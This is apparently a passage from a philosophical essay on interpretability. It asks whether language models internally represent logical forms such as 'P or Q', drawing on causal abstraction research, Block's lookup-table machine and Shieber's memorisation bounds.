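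A high score would be evidence that the network draws the conclusion in two stages, the first of which affects the second. We couldn't learn this from the answers alone. But the score also depends on which prompts we use. If every second premise is a denial, the shortcut model that names whichever activity the premise leaves out could match our algorithm perfectly, with "denied" recording only which activity the premise mentions. To tell the two apart, we would need prompts in which the second premise is "Jane is watching a show", which denies neither activity and implies nothing about John.

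### A match without "P or Q"

Neither variable has the form "P or Q". "Denied" has two values, and "remaining" holds a single alternative. The toy system with four numbers shows that a perfect match doesn't require a state of that form. Its numbers are for both P and Q, only P, only Q, and neither, in that order. After "P or Q", its state is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). We can represent "not P" as (0, 0, 1, 1), with a 1 for each case the premise allows. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and rescaling gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so John is reading.

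The list for the second premise corresponds to "denied", and the final state corresponds to "remaining". If we swap in the list for "not Q", (0, 1, 0, 1), the result is (0, 1, 0, 0), which means that Jane is watching, as the algorithm predicts. A program that applied disjunctive syllogism to inner sentences would pass the same test. The match therefore supports an explanation that uses the two variables, but it doesn't show whether the network represents the first premise as a sentence.

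To find out, we would need an algorithm with separate variables for P, Q and "or", such as the one implied by the replacement tests in the previous section. A better test would use two premises that mean the same but differ in form. For example, "It is not the case that Jane is not watching a show and John is not reading a book" has an outer negation that "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" lacks. If the network has a separate part for the outer negation, replacing it with the corresponding part from a sentence that begins "It is the case that" should make the model conclude that neither person is busy. Making the same replacement when the model has read the "or" sentence should not have this effect.

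In the toy system, both sentences produce the same four numbers, so any given change to those numbers would have the same effect after either sentence. A network that behaved as the sentence-based algorithm predicts, including with new sentences and other logical words, would be evidence for internal logical forms. The parts of such a form might turn out to be the activations at the input words. These would still count as structure that the network uses, but we would want to know whether the network could also build such structure for a premise it had inferred.

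### The case for causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use these ideas to say what it is for a brain or a network to carry out an algorithm. On their view, a computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, so it should tell us what would happen if we changed the system. They treat an algorithm as a causal model, which consists of variables and functions that determine their values. A system implements the algorithm if we can get from one to the other in two steps:

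1. Translation. We describe the system with new variables without losing information. For instance, we could replace two activations with their sum and their difference.
2. Constructive abstraction. We match groups of these variables to the algorithm's variables, ignoring some distinctions, in such a way that interventions on the two have matching effects.

The main example is a task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In a small hand-built network, a pair of inputs x and y produces two activations, x − y and y − x, with any negative result replaced by 0. Inputs of 1 and 1 give (0, 0), while 1 and 0 give (1, 0). "The pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two activations being equal. In a network trained on such a task, researchers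 could not match the algorithm to the raw activations, but they could after rotating them.

Geiger and colleagues use the same idea to explain how an internal state can represent something. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A state can meet these conditions through its causal role, so by this standard a network could represent that the first alternative has been ruled out, whatever form the state takes.

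They also distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. If we explain a child's success at the task with shapes and faces by the algorithm above, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was too general. A good explanation of a model's answer about Jane and John should likewise help us predict its answer about flugels.

### When too many algorithms match

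Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even tiny networks match many algorithms, so finding one match tells us less than it would if only one algorithm could match. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly, and each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical operations in about 536 ways on average.

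Exclusive or, "exactly one of A and B", can be written as "A or B, and not both" or as "A and not B, or B and not A". These have different logical forms but are true in the same cases. Méloux and colleagues then tested two candidate algorithms for exclusive or on the network and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. So even a perfect match doesn't show which of several equivalent forms a network uses.

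Larger networks had more explanations, though training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. Nobody has shown that language models have this problem to the same degree. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

Almost any algorithm will match a network if the mapping between them is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations identify the input. A mapping can then in effect look up what the algorithm would output and choose activations that produce it.

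They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi. The algorithm uses the order of the names to choose the right one. With a flexible mapping, they got perfect interchange accuracy from language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the mapping.

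### Restricting the mappings

Researchers usually address this by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the same experiment, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model had been fully trained. With this restriction, however, researchers will miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position. They know of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

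Linear mappings can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model in which one activation records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing, and another determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the first is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. The second is −1 for both, and the model writes "is" when this second activation is negative and "are" when it is positive.

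We can also describe these two activations by their sum and difference. "The man" gives (−3, −1), with a sum of −4 and a difference of −2. "The woman" gives (3, −1), with a sum of 2. If we give the man's sentence the woman's sum and keep its own difference, the activations become (0, 2), and the model writes "are". The opposite swap produces "is". These swaps make the model seem to follow the absurd rule that men take "is" and women take "are".

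The model's ordinary answers reveal this mistake, because it writes "the woman is". They would help less with our algorithm for Jane and John, which gives the right answers anyway. A mapping could combine a direction that only encodes which name is in the second premise with an unrelated direction that makes the model output "Jane" or "John". Sutter, Yao and colleagues report similar false matches in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

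Another restriction is to require the mapping to work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' flexible mapping failed on names it had not been trained on. Geiger and colleagues also favour this restriction because they want explanations that predict new behaviour. However, we still have to decide which new inputs count. If we require success with every topic and wording, we may reject a mechanism that the model does use for a narrower range of problems, as GPT-2 seems to do with syllogisms.

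Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the smallest circuit, but this didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. A single extra unit also seems a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. A stricter standard would require researchers to also account for the components they leave out of the circuit. This standard would count against the syllogism circuit when the premises are false, because other heads then affect the answer.

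One could also accept several explanations if each lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough to correct a model's mistakes. But if an algorithm based on sentences and one based on possible cases both meet this standard, that gives us no reason to say that the network represents "P or Q" in one form rather than the other.

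## Whether explaining inference requires looking inside the model

Several algorithms can match the same network equally well, so looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a single explanation of its inferences. Researchers also disagree about how much, if at all, they need to look inside. The philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede think interpretability research should start from what models do in many different settings. Millière and Buckner think such research needs both careful behavioural experiments and interventions on activations.

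### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, want to answer practical questions, such as when we can trust a language model and how to predict what it will do. Many researchers approach these questions by looking for beliefs, desires and intentions inside the model. These researchers list what a belief is supposed to do, as Herrmann and Levinstein did with their four criteria, and count an internal state as a belief if it does those things.

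Friedman and Duede mainly object that a state could meet such criteria without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from taking it for granted for a practical purpose, which Michael Bratman called acceptance. Someone ordering food for a party may take it for granted that every guest will come, without believing it, because running out would be embarrassing. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief should depend on the evidence and stay the same across contexts.

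A model that merely took the premises about Jane and John for granted would still use them to produce its answer and keep them roughly consistent with each other. A probe trained on true and false sentences could therefore give the same result whether the model believed the premises or only took them for granted. To distinguish these cases, we would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. For example, we could tell the model that a wrong answer will get John into trouble, which raises the stakes but isn't evidence about what he is doing. In another conversation, we could tell it that whoever reported on Jane is often mistaken.

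This objection applies to the way researchers have trained probes, and a better probe might overcome it. Researchers could record activations while varying the stakes and the evidence, though Friedman and Duede think designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself. The distinction also matters less for inference than for belief, since the premises entail Q either way. But it would matter if we wanted to know whether the model will still rely on Q in another context.

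Friedman and Duede find a parallel in a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who criticised neuroscientists for concentrating on neural circuits. Nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone. We have to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before we can ask what feathers contribute to flight.

Another of their examples is a kind of fish that uses an electric field to find objects in the dark. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field so that the two fields don't interfere. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After observing how the fish catch prey, they realised that such broad signals are mainly used for communication, whereas prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

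Circuit researchers can miss things in the same way. Hong and colleagues found heads that responded to the difference between "and" and "or" only in the model that had to handle both words.

Friedman and Duede call their alternative "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis". They treat a conversation as a language model's environment and suggest varying four parts of it: the model's training and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the available tools, and the earlier messages. Researchers would record what the model does with its tools as well as what it writes.

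One of their examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about such issues, both their stated opinions and choices shifted. The researchers could establish this without deciding whether the models had beliefs.

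Friedman and Duede also want tests to be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. A severe test of whether a model's answers depend on entailment would again need both valid and invalid arguments. With ten of each, a model that guesses has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of getting all twenty right. But a model that uses a shortcut might still pass, so we can make a test severe only against alternatives we have thought of.

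They admit that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, and they think cautious, gradual progress is appropriate for a powerful technology. They expect internal methods to provide part of the answer, though not the largest part.

### The case for using both

Millière and Buckner begin by distinguishing performance from competence. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training text, or because a superficial pattern matches the right answers. It may also score badly at something it can do because of an unrelated difficulty. Models have failed on variations of the question "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?", which suggests that they were responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the question asked.

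Millière and Buckner therefore argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that memorization is the first explanation to rule out. They compare a model that has memorized its answers to a student who found the answer key online. This is a realistic possibility because neural networks can learn the labels of millions of items even when researchers have assigned them at random, so that there is no principle to learn.

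A 2026 survey shows how behavioural tests and interventions on a model's internal states work together in research on grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Many behavioural tests of this kind suggest that models are sensitive to grammatical structure. To rule out memorized examples, researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject. Other researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and it became worse at choosing the verb. The behavioural tests establish that models can choose the right verb, and the intervention shows that this model used information about singular and plural to do so.

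Millière and Buckner agree with Friedman and Duede that probes aren't enough. If you threw block letters into a pond, someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Millière and Buckner conclude that researchers need to intervene, whereas Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe more behaviour. Inference is a good test of this disagreement because a system can give the right answers without inferring them.

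### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers consider every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour and store those in which one party's replies make sense. They might choose the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored sequences that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After each further sentence from the user, the machine does the same with the sequences that begin with the whole conversation so far.

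If a user typed the premises about Jane and John and asked what John was doing, the machine would reply that he was reading a book. If the second premise were different, its reply would change accordingly. Yet Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

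The machine is a harder case for output-level explanations than a model with a shortcut, because its answers do depend on what the premises entail. In a way, it even gives the answer "John is reading" because the premises entail it, since that is why the programmers chose the reply. But the programmers drew the inference before the conversation began, and the machine only looks up the result. An output-level explanation can therefore be correct about an answer even if the system inferred nothing. To call the process inference, we also need to know that the system isn't just retrieving someone else's conclusion.

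*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign would be ignorance of recent events, but Block had already pointed out that an intelligent person could be just as ignorant after 25 years on a desert island.

Testing more outputs can't show that a machine is using a lookup table if the table can be any size, because a longer table will pass a longer test. Block estimated that the table would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He thought this didn't matter, because he only needed the machine to be logically possible.

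In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber showed how much we can learn if we do limit the size of the table. His argument starts with random sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The probability that it succeeds in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is then less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A sample can therefore provide strong evidence about conversations that nobody has held.

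Storage limits how long a machine could pass a Turing test by looking up memorized replies in a table. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that English speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so six seconds of it could take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, different courses. The number doubles with each additional bit, and the table must cover a large fraction of them. Shieber calculates that a machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density could last about 5.6 seconds. Even at the physical limit of storage, no such machine could last more than about 27 seconds, because a bigger one would take too long to retrieve its replies.

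We can make a similar calculation for a language model. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits. A thousand names and a thousand activities make a million sentences like "Jane is watching a show", which give a trillion ordered pairs for "P or Q". A table with one bit for each pair would be about eight times the size of the model. If the model correctly answered questions about a large random sample of these pairs, it could not be looking up each answer separately. Millière and Buckner also conclude that language models are not literally Block's machine, because the models produce text that wasn't in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorize.

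Block would say that by limiting storage we concede his point that internal facts matter. We do, but the only internal fact we need is the model's size, and we can't infer the form of its internal states from that. The calculation also rules out only a literal table, since a model could answer all trillion questions with a simple shortcut that takes up very little space.

### Models that agree on every test

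Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that one model can do well on a benchmark through sound computation and another through a brittle shortcut. If the two models would answer some untested question differently, their outputs could in principle tell them apart, but in practice we may not know which question to ask.

Internal evidence can help with the search. Suppose a network learns to recognise properly matched brackets, and every incorrect example in its training data has more brackets of one kind than the other. It could learn to count the brackets of each kind, or to pair each opening bracket with a later closing one and check that none are left over. Both methods classify the training examples correctly, but counting wrongly accepts ")(", which has one of each in the wrong order.

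*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines many models trained on a bracket task and on forming English questions. Certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar ones, even where interventions suggested the patterns suppressed this behaviour. An internal feature can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without helping to cause it.

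Two systems could also give the same outputs, with the same probabilities, for every possible input. For example, the four-number toy system and a program that applies rules to inner sentences could do this if we consider only two sentences. We could then tell them apart only by looking inside. But an output-level explanation would be equally true of both, because it leaves out how they differ. It would also leave unexplained how either system works, as Cummins would object.

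### A valid conclusion reached by a shortcut

Researchers have often detected shortcuts from outputs alone. Lee and colleagues recount that on popular datasets for judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, models could often predict the right label after seeing only one of the sentences. A model that does this can't be responding to the relation between the two sentences. Varying the second premise in the Jane and John example similarly exposes the shortcut.

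Someone who looks inside the model needs varied inputs too. Lee and colleagues imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model with a neuron that makes it use the masculine word for "the". Every doctor in the training data is male, and every male is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to males, and we would have to try sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs to tell which.

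Outputs may still not show what produced a particular answer. Suppose a model contains two processes. One works out which alternative remains, and the other names whichever activity the second premise leaves out. If the first always overrides the second when they disagree, the model will be right every time. When both favour "John is reading a book", we can't tell from any number of outputs whether one or both produced that answer. We could find out by disabling each process in turn. If the model still gives the answer whichever process is disabled, each was enough by itself, and it would be a mistake to look for a single process responsible.

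### Which questions need internal evidence

We often need only a model's record on similar questions to predict its answer. Its output probabilities can also show when it is likely to be wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a correct answer had a higher probability than an incorrect one 81% of the time, which was slightly better than any method that used activations. When the questions or their format changed, activations were usually more useful.

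Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in a paper on causal abstraction that in one sense we already know every low-level cause of a network's output, since we can calculate every step. But to explain why a model gave one conclusion and not another, we have to pick out the details that made a difference. If we want to know why the model said that John is reading and not that Jane is watching, the important detail is usually which of the two activities the second premise denied, and we can establish this by changing the premise. We need internal evidence only to tell apart two possible processes that would give the same answers to every question we could ask.

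Errors are harder to explain from outputs. If a model stops making mistakes when we replace familiar words with invented ones, we can conclude that the content was interfering. But suppose a model accepts both premises and then denies that John is reading. It may have lost track of the "not" in the second premise, or it may have registered the "not" but failed to combine the two premises. We could ask it to repeat the second premise, but it might copy the words correctly without having used them correctly in its inference.

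Millière and Buckner use an example from grammar to show how to investigate such an error. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe can test whether its activations encode the subject as plural. Researchers can then shift the activations towards "singular" without changing the other information they encode. If the model now writes a singular verb, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. In our example, we could test whether the model's activations encode Jane as watching or not watching, shift them if necessary, and see whether the model then concludes that John is reading.

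Huang and colleagues found that internal evidence had the clearest advantage in predicting a model's behaviour on new kinds of problem. In one task, the model had to determine whether an item's price was between two limits. They first identified the activations that carried the key steps on ordinary questions. They then copied the corresponding activations from an unfamiliar question into the model's processing of ordinary questions that it had answered correctly. If this produced the answer expected from those steps, the model was probably using the same method on the unfamiliar question, so they predicted that it would answer that question correctly.

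With prices in dollars, the model's output probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 79% of the time, and the internal method did so 91% of the time. When the researchers changed the dollar sign to a lira sign, these figures fell to 63% and 86%. Across five tasks, each with two such changes, the internal method was the best predictor in eight of the ten tests.

These changes affected the format, language or wording, but not the problem. The experiments therefore don't show that someone who understands how a model handles "or" could forecast how it will handle "unless". The method also depends on knowing which steps the model uses, and the researchers knew very little about the steps it used for the general-knowledge questions. We still need outputs to check any forecast, but internal evidence can give us a forecast before we have many outputs of the new kind.

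Repairing a fault doesn't always require evidence from inside the model. Developers can retrain a model on examples where a shortcut fails, and Lee and colleagues describe several such methods that worked for judging entailment. But understanding the mechanism can make the repair more precise. Lee and colleagues also cite a system for assessing knee X-rays that first predicts medical features specified by experts and then uses them to grade the knee. When doctors corrected the predicted features, the grades improved significantly.

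That system worked because its designers had built the features in. Lee and colleagues are less optimistic about features that researchers find in language models after training. Changing one often affects several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Researchers therefore need to test the model's behaviour after a repair to see whether the fault has gone and what else has changed.

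### A mechanism need not have logical form

Even when we need to know the mechanism, it may not contain anything of the form "P or Q". In the price task, the right answer is "yes" if the item costs more than the lower limit and less than the upper one. Researchers describe this with the word "and", but a network could carry the result of each comparison and combine the two without a separate part for "and". Similarly, to explain an error about Jane, we may need to find the state that records whether she is watching a show, but that state could be a single number.

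Block insists that internal processing matters to intelligence, but he rules out only certain processes, such as looking up replies in a table, and doesn't require every intelligent system to work in the same way. For example, a machine could draw inferences from English sentences by applying rules directly to English, or by first translating the sentences into an artificial language that displays their logical form. If we discovered that Martians used one of these methods and we used the other, Block thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent.

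Both of Block's designs use inner sentences, so his example doesn't show that a system could do without them. The toy system is a better example. To explain or fix one of its errors, we would need to know what each of its four numbers stands for.

Internal logical forms could still be part of the best explanation of a particular language model. If a model passed the replacement tests for P, Q and "or" described earlier, researchers would have good reason to cite logical form when predicting its behaviour or repairing it. Their evidence would be how the model's parts behave, rather than the fact that its inferences have a mechanism.
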